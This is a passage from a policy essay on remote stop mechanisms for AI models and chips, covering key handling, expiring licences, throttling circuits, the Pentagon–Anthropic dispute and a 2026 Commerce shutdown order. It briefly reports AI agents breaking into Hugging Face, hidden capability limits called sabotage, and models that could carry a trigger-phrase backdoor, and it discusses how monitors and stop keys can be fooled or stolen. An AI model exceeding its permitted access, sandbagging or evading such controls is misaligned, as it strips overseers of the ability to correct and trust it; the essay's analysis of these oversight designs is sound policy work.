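A stop command that requires a valid signature avoids this problem, because an attacker cannot forge a signature by planting text. But some proposals would halt a machine automatically when a monitor detects dangerous behaviour. An attacker who can imitate the signs of danger could trigger this kind of stop without a key. Steinberg and Gal's results suggest that requiring the monitor to have stronger evidence before it stops the machine would make it somewhat less useful in a real emergency.

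### How far phones and cars resemble AI chips

None of these attackers stole a signing key. In Austin the intruder used a colleague's password, the extortionists used hijacked accounts, and the attacks on safety filters needed no credentials. Schneier was right that control would reach the wrong hands, although in the first two cases it did so through ordinary logins. An estimate of the risk to a stop key has to include everyone who can request a stop, as well as the vault that holds the key.

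It is harder to say how often misuse happens. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's post about Austin, was amazed that the Austin case was the first misuse in ten years. Another reader replied that there had been other abuses on a smaller scale. Neither gave figures, and, as with wiretap systems, there is no total against which to measure the number of misuses.

The harm in each case was small, largely because each password controlled so little. Suppose 100,000 machines have a remote stop, and each credential holder has a 0.1% chance of losing control of the credential in any year. If 1,000 holders control 100 machines each, about one compromise a year is expected, and it stops 100 machines. If a single holder controls all 100,000, a compromise happens once in a thousand years on average and stops them all. Both arrangements lose an average of 100 machines a year to false stops, but the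 first produces regular minor incidents that people can learn from, whereas the second may run for decades without an incident before every machine stops at once.

Phones and cars are close to the first arrangement, and a national authority over AI chips would be close to the second. The cars are a better parallel than the phones in one respect, because the dealer controls the switch and the driver may not want it there. Recovering from a stolen stop key would take more than the password reset that was enough in Austin.

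The closest parallel to a chip authority is the central service behind each of these systems. Apple's could lock a very large number of phones, and the company that ran the website for the Austin dealership served other dealers too. In both incidents the attackers got in through customers' accounts, and there is no sign that they reached the central service. That is a fair point in favour of remote stops, but these attacks were a weak test. The extortionists wanted $100 a phone, and an official at the dealership believed that his former colleague had meant the attack as a harmless prank. A government that wanted to shut down a rival's data centres would try much harder to reach the central key.

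## Do operators and vendors already hold the power to stop AI systems?

The cryptographers objected to escrow keys because they create a new path to the data, so all of the risk comes from the key. But someone other than the user can already switch off many AI systems. For those systems, only the added risk can be attributed to a shutdown mandate.

How much a mandated stop adds to the risk of a malicious shutdown, relative to the existing risk, depends on how easily attackers can already halt the system. Suppose an attacker has a probability q each year of halting it through existing controls, and the mandate creates an independent second route with probability p. The chance that at least one route works is q + p − qp, which is close to q + p when both are small. If q is 2% and p is 0.1%, the mandate raises the risk from 2% to about 2.1%. If q is only 0.01%, the same mandate makes an outage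 about eleven times as likely, and the stop key becomes the main danger.

### Hosted models

The operator of a hosted model can stop it at any time, and so can the cloud provider if the operator rents servers. Customers can also cut themselves off without anyone's help. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, including Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), most of the agencies that cut off Claude gave the order within hours, and by the end of the following week the Treasury's staff could no longer use it. None of them needed a special mechanism. The Pentagon gave itself six months to move to another supplier.

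Operators can also interfere with a model in less visible ways. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that this version refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic dropped hidden limits on what one of its models could do, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

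Customers of a hosted model already depend on the operator's honesty and security. An intruder with administrator access could halt the service, and might also be able to read customers' requests or change the answers. A law requiring operators to keep a working off switch would give such an intruder almost no new power. The risk would grow if the law also gave an outside authority its own command channel, because an attacker could then break in through the authority instead of the operator.

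### The Pentagon's fear of being switched off

An AI company has much less power over a model after handing it to a customer. This became a legal issue in 2026, when the Pentagon said Anthropic might disable Claude during a war.

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. During talks over a new contract, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or subvert national security systems. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, justified the designation in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during operations. In a court declaration on 17 March,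 he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would do one or the other.

Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, the company had no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In the California case, its head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said that Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. He said that the deployed model does not change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, he said, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. He added that the disputed restrictions on use were only contract terms, which the company had no technical way to enforce.

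Nobody contradicted Ramasamy's account, which would otherwise deserve some suspicion because he worked for one of the parties. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's record did not describe, "even at a high level", any technology that would let Anthropic disable Claude during an operation.

The government then changed its argument. Michael's second declaration, a week after the first, left out the shut-off and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the threat was a "poisoned" update. The court answered that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates without detection. Anthropic would find this slightly harder than most of them, because it cannot patch Claude like ordinary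 software and has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it. Those tests are a real safeguard, but a model that misbehaved only in response to one particular phrase would probably pass them.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. A month later the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon over a designation under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and held that the company's motives did not matter. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights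 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The restrictions Katsas had in mind resemble a stop, since they make a system decline work its owner wants done. But they are already part of the model when it is delivered, so nobody can switch them on remotely later, and there is no key to steal. The fear he described is about what Anthropic might put into the next version.

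Outside the courts, the commentator Galligan argued against the Pentagon in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through* that a version of Claude without its restrictions would be like an encryption backdoor, because others could copy it, steal it or demand their own. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns the theft of a working model, which would give a thief far more than a stop key would.

### What an update key can do

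The government's case ended with updates, through which most vendors keep some power over products they have already sold. The vendor signs new firmware or a new driver (the program an operating system uses to control a piece of hardware) with its update key, and the device accepts the signed code. Since that code can determine whether and how the device runs, anyone who can get malicious code signed and installed can stop the device, and may also be able to copy its data or corrupt its results.

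A vendor's update channel can stop millions of computers, as an accident in July 2024 showed. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Nvidia signs firmware too, and its recent chips cannot run firmware without a valid Nvidia signature, which already limits what owners can do. For years, volunteers who wrote an independent driver could not run some newer Nvidia graphics cards at full speed because they lacked the signed firmware the cards required. In 2021 Nvidia sold a card, the RTX 3060, that roughly halved its own speed when it detected that its owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The chip, its firmware and the driver enforced the limit together. Within weeks, Nvidia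 accidentally published a driver that removed the limit.

None of this contradicts Nvidia's statement that its chips have no kill switches. The company announced the mining limit openly, and it was not a remote stop. Nvidia's ability to write a harmful function doesn't mean it has written one, and nothing public suggests that it has. But the statement describes the chips as they are now, and Nvidia could change what they do by signing a new update.

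Nvidia contrasts kill switches with patching done "with the user's knowledge and consent". The point about consent is a good one, because a data centre's operator chooses when to install new firmware and can try it on a few machines first, so a malicious update would probably not stop everything at once. The point about knowledge is weaker, because customers usually receive firmware in a form they cannot easily read and have to take the vendor's word for what it does.

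### Would a stop key add much to that?

Defenders of remote stops can argue that society already tolerates keys that could disable very large numbers of machines, so one more adds little. Ray Ozzie made the same argument for his phone-unlocking key, and it works better for a stop key. An update key is the more dangerous of the two, since a thief could use it to stop machines and to do much else besides. Ozzie's critics objected that manufacturers would have to use his access key every day, but an authority might leave a stop key offline for years. (A licence-renewal design loses this advantage, because its key signs new licences all the time.)

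The argument assumes that the vendor would hold both keys under the same protection. If a government agency held the stop key, a thief could attack the agency instead of the vendor, and all of the risk from that key would be new.

A more serious difficulty is that update keys are tolerable largely because owners can postpone an update and see whether it breaks other people's machines. A stop command meant for smuggled chips cannot allow that delay, because a smuggler would never install it. The stop key would therefore lack one of the main safeguards around the update key, even if both were kept in the same vault.

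Update keys also have a benefit that justifies their risk. Without them, vendors could not repair the flaws that attackers find every month, so abolishing them would probably make computers less safe. People who accept update keys for this reason have not agreed to a second key for stopping AI systems, which would have to be justified by its own benefits.

### When attackers got hold of signing power

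Signing systems have a worse record than the update-key argument suggests. By 2019, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence had got into SolarWinds, which sold network management software. They planted a program that swapped in altered source code while the company was building its product, so they did not need to steal its signing key. In 2020 SolarWinds signed the altered product and sent it to customers as a normal update. Up to 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers then spied on about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies, and nobody noticed for months.

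A stop authority could make the same mistake. If intruders can change the request that reaches the signing machine, for example by altering the list of chips to halt, the machine will sign the wrong command however secure it is.

An extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia in February 2022 and published two of its code-signing certificates and their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because it made an exception for old drivers. Within days, researchers found malicious programs that carried Nvidia's signature. There is no public report that the group took the keys for Nvidia's chip firmware, a theft that would have been far worse. The group also demanded that Nvidia remove the cryptocurrency-mining limit from its graphics cards. This is a small precedent for the worry that people who resent a control on chips will attack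 the company that maintains it.

The Microsoft case of 2023 involved a signing key for user logins instead of software. Hackers linked to China used it to forge the tokens that prove someone has logged in, and then read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's software it also worked for organisations' accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The board also found that Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage. The managers of a stop key would also be tempted to stop replacing it, since a mistake while changing the key on a million chips might halt them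 all.

In all three cases the hackers mostly wanted information or money. But attackers have also used an update channel to stop machines. In June 2017 Russian military hackers sent destructive software called NotPetya through the updates of a Ukrainian tax program. It made computers unusable at companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya is the best evidence that a state will sometimes cause a mass outage when it gets the chance. It is weaker evidence about stolen stop keys, because the hackers had taken over the tax program's update server and the software spread far beyond the machines that received the update.

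### Clean records and the rule of three

Many vendors have had no such disaster. Apple, for instance, has signed iPhone software since 2007 without any publicly known theft of the key. Clean records are weak evidence here, as they were for wiretap systems, and a statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how weak. Count one key in service for one year as a key-year, and suppose that each key-year carries the same independent probability p of compromise. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of N clean key-years satisfies

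(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/N. The annual risk is therefore no higher than about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

| Key-years without a known compromise | 95% upper limit on annual risk |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 15% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even 100 key-years without a compromise, such as ten vendors each running one key for ten years, would be consistent with a risk of up to 3% a year. At that rate, a single key would have a 46% chance of being compromised within twenty years. The true risk may be far lower, since the rule gives only an upper limit. But no vendor has run a single key for even 100 years, and a claim that the risk is only one in 10,000 a year would need about 30,000 key-years without a compromise to support it.

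As with wiretap systems, undetected thefts would raise the upper limit. Counting only the vendors with clean records, after seeing who failed, would also make the estimate too low. If a fair sample of 1,000 key-years included three compromises, the best estimate would be 0.3% a year and the upper limit about 0.8%. Nobody has published such a sample, so the record of signing keys can't rule out either the objectors' fears or the defenders' confidence.

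### What a mandate would add in each place

The added risk depends mostly on who can already stop the system.

| Where the stop sits | Who can already stop the system | New risk from a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The operator, and the cloud provider if there is one | Very little, unless an outsider gets a separate command channel |
| Rented servers | The cloud provider and its customer | Very little, on the same condition |
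| Model delivered to a customer's own servers | The customer | Substantial, because the supplier has no remote control to begin with |
| Ordinary software on a customer's machine | The customer, and often the vendor through updates | Small if the vendor already controls automatic updates, larger if it does not |
| Chip firmware | The chip's owner, and the vendor if the owner installs its updates | Moderate to large, depending on who holds the key and whether the owner can refuse |
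| Chip circuitry | The chip's owner | Nearly all of it new, and very hard to correct |

The update-key argument is strongest for firmware that the vendor already signs. If the same vendor controlled the stop and owners could postpone it like any other update, it would add little risk, but it would also do little against smugglers, who would postpone it indefinitely. A mandatory stop that owners could not refuse would create a power that Nvidia's update key does not give it today. A thief with a common stop key for chips could halt the models of competing AI companies, not just those of a single company, as an intruder there can.

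## Can a remote stop be designed to escape the objection?

A thief with a shared stop key could halt many companies' AI chips at once, so designers have tried to make the key harder to steal or less useful once stolen. The simplest approach is to keep the key offline and divide it among several holders. Other designs replace the stop command with a licence that expires, or slow the chips instead of halting them.

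### Keeping the stop key offline

In 2015 Abelson and colleagues wrote that police wanted data too quickly for anyone to keep the access keys offline or split them. A stop key would be much easier to protect in these ways, because an authority might go years without sending a genuine stop and only a few officials would need to request one. It could stay in a vault, on a machine with no network connection. Attackers on the internet could not reach it there, but they might still deceive the people who use it.

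How quickly a remote stop must work depends on its purpose. One more day makes little difference if a company has been running smuggled chips for months, but an out-of-control AI system may have to be stopped within minutes. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI then adopted a procedure in which a monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Several key holders could hardly reach their vaults in half an hour, and a fully automatic stop would need a key that software could use at any moment.

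But OpenAI is stopping its own systems, which requires no chip key. An outside authority's key matters only when the operator cannot or will not act. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If warnings usually came that early, the key holders would have time to assemble, but a company's estimate about one past incident is weak evidence that warnings usually do.

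The two demands can therefore be largely separated. Operators can keep a fast stop over their own machines, and an authority can keep a slow one in a vault. This arrangement fails if an AI system spreads quickly across machines whose operators don't notice or don't cooperate. To prepare for that, the holders could sign a stop order in advance and lock it away. They could then send it within minutes, but so could anyone who stole it. Giving the order an expiry date and restricting it to a short list of chips would limit the damage from a theft.

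### Splitting the key

A key can be split among five holders so that any three of them, but no fewer, can sign an order. In a threshold signature, each holder's machine computes part of the signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature. The complete key never has to exist in one place, which avoids the weak point that the cryptographers expected in 1997 wherever the parts of a split key came together.

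Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of compromise in any year, independently of the others, and that the holders repair every compromise at the end of the year. A thief then has to obtain three shares within the same year. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five and five ways to choose four, so with p = 0.01 the annual chance that a thief succeeds is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.00001

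or about 0.001%. Over twenty years it comes to about 0.02%, compared with 18% for a single holder who is just as careful.

Much of this improvement comes from the yearly repair. If stolen shares stayed useful forever, a patient thief could collect them one at a time, and the twenty-year risk would be about 4.5%. Rather than wait for evidence of a theft, which may go unnoticed, the holders can replace all five shares every year with new shares of the same key. This makes any share stolen earlier useless. The matching public key does not change, so this works even if the manufacturer has wired it into the chips. Replacing the shares no longer helps once a thief has three current ones.

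Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but also makes a genuine order more likely to fail. The last column of this table assumes that each holder is out of reach 5% of the time, again independently:

| Signatures needed | Annual chance that thieves can forge an order | Chance that a genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
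| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 23% |

Real holders are never fully independent, so the smallest of these numbers can't be taken literally. All five might store their shares in the same model of hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that signs messages without releasing the key. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that someone found a flaw that opened every such module, the risk under the three-of-five rule would rise from 0.001% to about 0.1%. Adding more holders with the same machine would not reduce that risk. Similarly, a contractor who services the equipment at three of the five sites may be able to reach three shares.

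The holders can also all make the same mistake. If they all rely on the same intelligence report or the same list of smuggled chips, an attacker who alters that document could get three honest people to sign a false stop. Separate suppliers, staff and sources of evidence would make the holders more independent, but separate checks take time, which is scarce in an emergency.

Splitting a key does not answer every objection to the power it confers. The government divided Clipper's key database between two agencies, yet Matt Blaze still thought that it had "amplified the risks extraordinarily", according to the National Academies. He objected partly to the database existing at all, because a conversation that a third party can decrypt is no longer private to the two parties having it. Similarly, a chip owner could accept that five careful holders are unlikely to lose the key and still object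 to an outsider having power over their chips.

There is also little practical experience with such schemes for AI chips. A closely related idea would require several parties to sign before a large training run can begin. Ansari rates this idea as speculative. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen if a signatory does not respond.

### Licences that run out

Good key handling does not prevent a smuggler from blocking the stop command before it reaches the chip, so some designers prefer licences that expire.

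*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer might add to existing chips through an update. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a fixed number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about eight days on a chip running at 1.41 billion cycles a second. The chip accepts a licence only if the regulator has signed it and its serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.

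This version can also be attacked through its firmware, which stores the regulator's public key and is signed by the manufacturer. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key, or an accomplice among its engineers, could produce firmware that ignores licences or obeys a different regulator. Petrie notes that both keys need protection. He also suggests splitting the regulator's key among several agencies, but that would not protect the manufacturer's key.

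His later design, the embedded off-switch, moves the check into the chip's circuits. Each of the thousands of security blocks generates a new random number, called a nonce, and needs a licence signed for that nonce. Because a block rejects a licence signed for any other nonce, the design doesn't have to trust the on-chip controller that collects the nonces or the owner who passes them on.

Ansari thinks Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add defences against tampering. But even if the blocks were five times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only about 2.5% of an Nvidia H100, so space is unlikely to determine whether anyone builds them.

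The number of signatures is a bigger problem. To show that nonces would almost never repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. A key that signs so often cannot be kept offline. If three of five holders had to approve every licence, their machines would have to be online together all day. The design therefore brings back the frequent use that the cryptographers objected to in 2015. An offline master key could approve temporary working keys, each valid for perhaps a week. But every block would then have to check two signatures, and a stolen working key would remain usable until it expired.

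### How renewal changes each failure

A stolen licence key can only keep chips running. Its theft would be a disaster for an authority that wants to control the chips, but for a hospital that fears an outage, it would be much less serious than the theft of a stop key. As countermeasures, Petrie proposes splitting the key among independent parties, keeping it in hardware security modules, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate batch keys limit the damage from one theft only if different people guard them. If the same five holders kept ten keys in the same five vaults, a thief who broke into three vaults would probably get all ten keys.

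Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places to prevent a saboteur from permanently disabling the chips by destroying every copy, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Splitting the key involves the same tradeoff. If three of five shares are needed to reconstruct the key, a thief has to steal three and a saboteur has to destroy three. If four are needed, the thief has to steal four, but the saboteur has to destroy only two.

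For a network failure that might outlast the licences, Petrie proposes sending the messages another way, such as by satellite link or by courier on a storage device. A courier is practical because, at about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, the requests from 100,000 chips would fit in about a gigabyte.

The authoriser can also stop the chips by withholding renewal, without any theft or sabotage. Splitting the key may make this easier. If all five holders have to sign, any one of them can prevent a false stop command by refusing, but refusing to sign a licence renewal causes a stop. Ansari reports a proposal that would require all, or a majority, of a group of governments to approve each operating licence. If all had to approve, every government in the group would have its own kill switch. A majority rule avoids this, although a large enough bloc could still shut everything down.

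Owners could protect themselves from a hostile or incompetent authoriser by keeping spare licences, which the firmware design allows. Petrie treats such stockpiling as an attack, because it would let owners keep running chips after the regulator had stopped issuing licences. He suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. The embedded off-switch prevents stockpiling more reliably, since nobody can obtain a licence before the block has generated the nonce. But a week's reserve that lets a smuggler ignore an intended stop would also keep a hospital running through a false one, and the chip cannot distinguish between the two.

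The hardware may determine how large that reserve has to be. Petrie's firmware design can record used licences in fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and he guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a service life of five years, a chip could use a new licence only about every 18 days, so an intended stop could take that long to work. Stopping chips within half an hour would require half-hour licences. In Petrie's example, the authoriser would then have to sign more than 550,000 licences a second, and any interruption longer than half an hour would halt every chip.

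### Has anyone built or tested these designs?

In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept for the firmware version in about three months. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licences, like the embedded off-switch, among the mechanisms that lack working prototypes.

Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes a check on firmware signatures and a defence against reinstalling old firmware. Petrie inferred from this that the chip had the most important features his design needed, though he could not tell how much secure memory was free. Intel has sold a product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay, and RAND compared it with its own proposal for licensed chips. But smugglers would have a stronger incentive to defeat a chip licence than Intel's customers have to cheat its system, because they could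 gain a data centre rather than a few processor features.

Petrie wanted auditors to review his firmware design and researchers independent of the chipmakers to attack it, because the makers would prefer something cheap that did not annoy their customers. No such test of either of his designs is on public record. The cryptographers cite a published protocol whose flaw went unnoticed for 17 years, which is a reason to want such a test before any chip ships. Even if a flaw stayed hidden for only half as long, the chips containing it would probably be out of use before anyone found it.

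The tests would also have to cover attacks by outsiders who want to stop a chip that has permission to run, since these are the main concern of the backdoor objection. Most of the attacks that Petrie lists, such as reusing licences, disturbing the voltage or editing the circuits, would instead help an owner run a chip without permission. A defence against unauthorised use may not prevent sabotage, and can even make it easier. For example, Petrie would put several types of block in each chip, with different cryptography, so that a flaw in one type does not free the whole chip. But the chip fails if any type halts, so a saboteur needs a flaw in only one type.

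One of the alternative blocks would also bring back something like a key escrow database. It uses a secret shared between the block and the authoriser, in case quantum computers break the usual signatures. The authoriser would have to store a secret for every such block, and a thief who copied those secrets could issue licences for all of those blocks.

According to Ansari, commercial cheats would mostly look for mistakes in software. A state could take chips apart and alter them individually, but that is too slow for thousands of chips. Ansari argues that the greater danger from a state is that it might corrupt the design or the factory, which would affect an entire production run. An attacker with that access could plant a hidden stop in any chip, licensed or not. An official off-switch would make this easier by providing circuits that can already halt the chip, much as the wiretapping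 component helped the intruders in Athens.

### One security module that can be updated

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) instead proposed building a hardened security module into every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was current and, where the rules required it, its operating licence was valid. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, but could withhold renewal if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or refused a legally required check on how it was being used. In the second case the mechanism would no longer be stop-only, because the check would involve information about the owner's work.

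An attacker who wanted to free a chip would have to defeat only one module instead of thousands of blocks, but the manufacturer could put all its physical protection in one place. If someone found a flaw in the module, it could be fixed, and owners would have "no choice but to update" to the corrected version. This is a good answer to Nvidia's complaint that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw. But owners could no longer postpone an update, and whoever controlled the update key could force bad firmware onto every chip.

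CNAS acknowledged that existing technology was not ready. Commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to strengthen them. It recommended that the government pay people who found flaws, beginning with a public prize for breaking the security features of current chips. It also proposed that the government introduce the mechanism gradually, relying on it in hostile places only after it had worked in easier ones. Some firms already offer protection against tampering. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* names Tamper Sec and Earendil, but its author was unsure how their products compared with what CNAS had in mind.

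A gradual introduction like this is close to what the cryptographers asked of governments in 2015, which was to publish the design and let outsiders attack it before making it compulsory. It would protect less if every chip already contained the mechanism during the trials. CNAS wrote that the government would not have to use these features immediately after mandating them. A dormant mechanism still gives attackers something to find, so owners would bear some of the risk from the day they installed the chips, perhaps years before anyone benefited.

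### Slowing chips instead of stopping them

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) object to a full-chip shutdown partly because it creates "a single point of failure", a phrase Nvidia's security chief also used. They add that it halts harmless work on the same chip. With two colleagues at Princeton, they designed circuits that slow AI models by restricting the chip's access to memory.

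A language model first processes the whole prompt, then generates the answer piece by piece. In the first phase, the chip keeps reusing data from its cache, a small, fast memory close to the processors. Reducing the usable cache to an eighth slowed this phase by 80% but the second by only 3%. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed the second phase by 80% and the first by 3%. An authority would therefore need both controls to slow a whole AI service. Most of the controls had much less effect on the six other programs the team tested, which included scientific and graphics software.

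The circuits are small and fast. Each control uses roughly 10,000 one-bit storage cells or fewer, and even the slowest settled within about 80,000 clock cycles, which is about 57 microseconds at the speed of an Nvidia A100. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake.) All these results come from a simulated A100, and nobody has built the circuits into a chip.

Slowing a chip instead of stopping it makes a false alarm less harmful, but how much less depends on what the chip is doing. For the 100,000 rented accelerators in the earlier example, a 48-hour stop cost $9.6 million in rent. An 80% slowdown for the same 48 hours would cost about $7.7 million, which is hardly better for an AI company, although a scientific simulation on the same chips might continue almost normally. Fine control also allows slowdowns too small to arouse suspicion. A 5% slowdown lasting a year would cost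 about $88 million, nine times as much as the stop. Ma and Forzani hide the controls from software so that an AI system cannot tamper with them, which means the owner could not look up the current setting either unless the chip had a separate indicator.

Throttling still has a single point of failure if one key can slow every chip. Ma and Forzani suggest two ways to trigger throttling. An outside authority could send a signed command, for which they cite Petrie's signature checks, but they do not say who that authority should be. Or the chip could detect dangerous behaviour itself. That would remove the key, but it would risk the same false triggers as today's safety filters, and reliable detection depends on advances in understanding AI models that researchers have not yet made.

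### What design can and cannot fix

For a remote stop aimed at smuggled chips, good key handling answers most of the cryptographers' objection about speed. A few people could each keep part of the key offline and combine the parts when needed. A licence-renewal design also removes the best-known danger, that a thief with one key could switch everything off.

These designs shift much of the remaining risk elsewhere. Licences replace the risk of theft with dependence on the authoriser's reliability and goodwill, and they require a key that is constantly in use. A module that accepts compulsory updates can be repaired, but the update key becomes more dangerous. Throttling reduces the damage from a false alarm but makes slow, quiet sabotage possible.

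No arrangement of keys protects owners from a decision that the rightful keyholders make together, or prevents a flaw shared by every chip from stopping them all at once. Design also cannot make a mechanism equally safe against false stops and evasion. Long licences that any one of several keyholders can renew reduce the risk of false stops, but they also help smugglers, who would need to steal only one key and would have plenty of time after each renewal. Requiring many signatures on short licences makes evasion harder, but honest customers would be the first to suffer when a keyholder failed to respond.

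## Who would be authorised, and would the power stay within its purpose?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company switched off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. The government had caused the kind of outage that critics of kill switches expect from hackers, and it did so without a stop key. Careful key handling does not protect against a stop that the authorities order themselves, so the risk also depends on who may give such an order, on what grounds, and who can overrule it.

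### The order of June 2026

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It ordered the company to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Americans could have kept their access, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

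The models were unavailable for 18 days. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). CEPA, a policy institute, complained that customers had no warning or transition period, and that the order hurt people who used the models to defend computer networks.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said other companies' public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass.

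Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government does not publish them and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

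Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce had cited two provisions. One concerns technology that military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, might exploit. But the order also applied to Canadians and Germans, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use of the models. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

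It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably qualify. But a customer who queries the model never sees the weights, and the Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rule on releases to foreigners exempts compiled software even though a determined engineer can reconstruct its source code.

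Rozenshtein was more generous, considering the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He objected mainly to the procedure, calling the order a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed facts and personality conflicts. He argued that Congress would have to set standards and define a process if the government meant to switch advanced models on and off. The headline of Small Wars Journal's summary, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), slightly overstates the problem. Commerce did have rules, but officials had written them for other purposes, and none specified when a flaw in an AI model justifies withdrawing it.

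The compromise formula counts only unauthorised parties, so it leaves out outages ordered by officials. Suppose thieves have a 0.1% chance each year of forging a stop order, and officials have a 2% chance of issuing one that turns out to be a mistake. Perfect protection of the keys would then remove only about a twentieth of the total risk. Both numbers are invented, but there is one recorded case of officials ordering a stop, which affected two leading models, and no recorded theft of an AI stop key.

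### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks after the letter, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government explicit power to stop AI models. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (*Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office).

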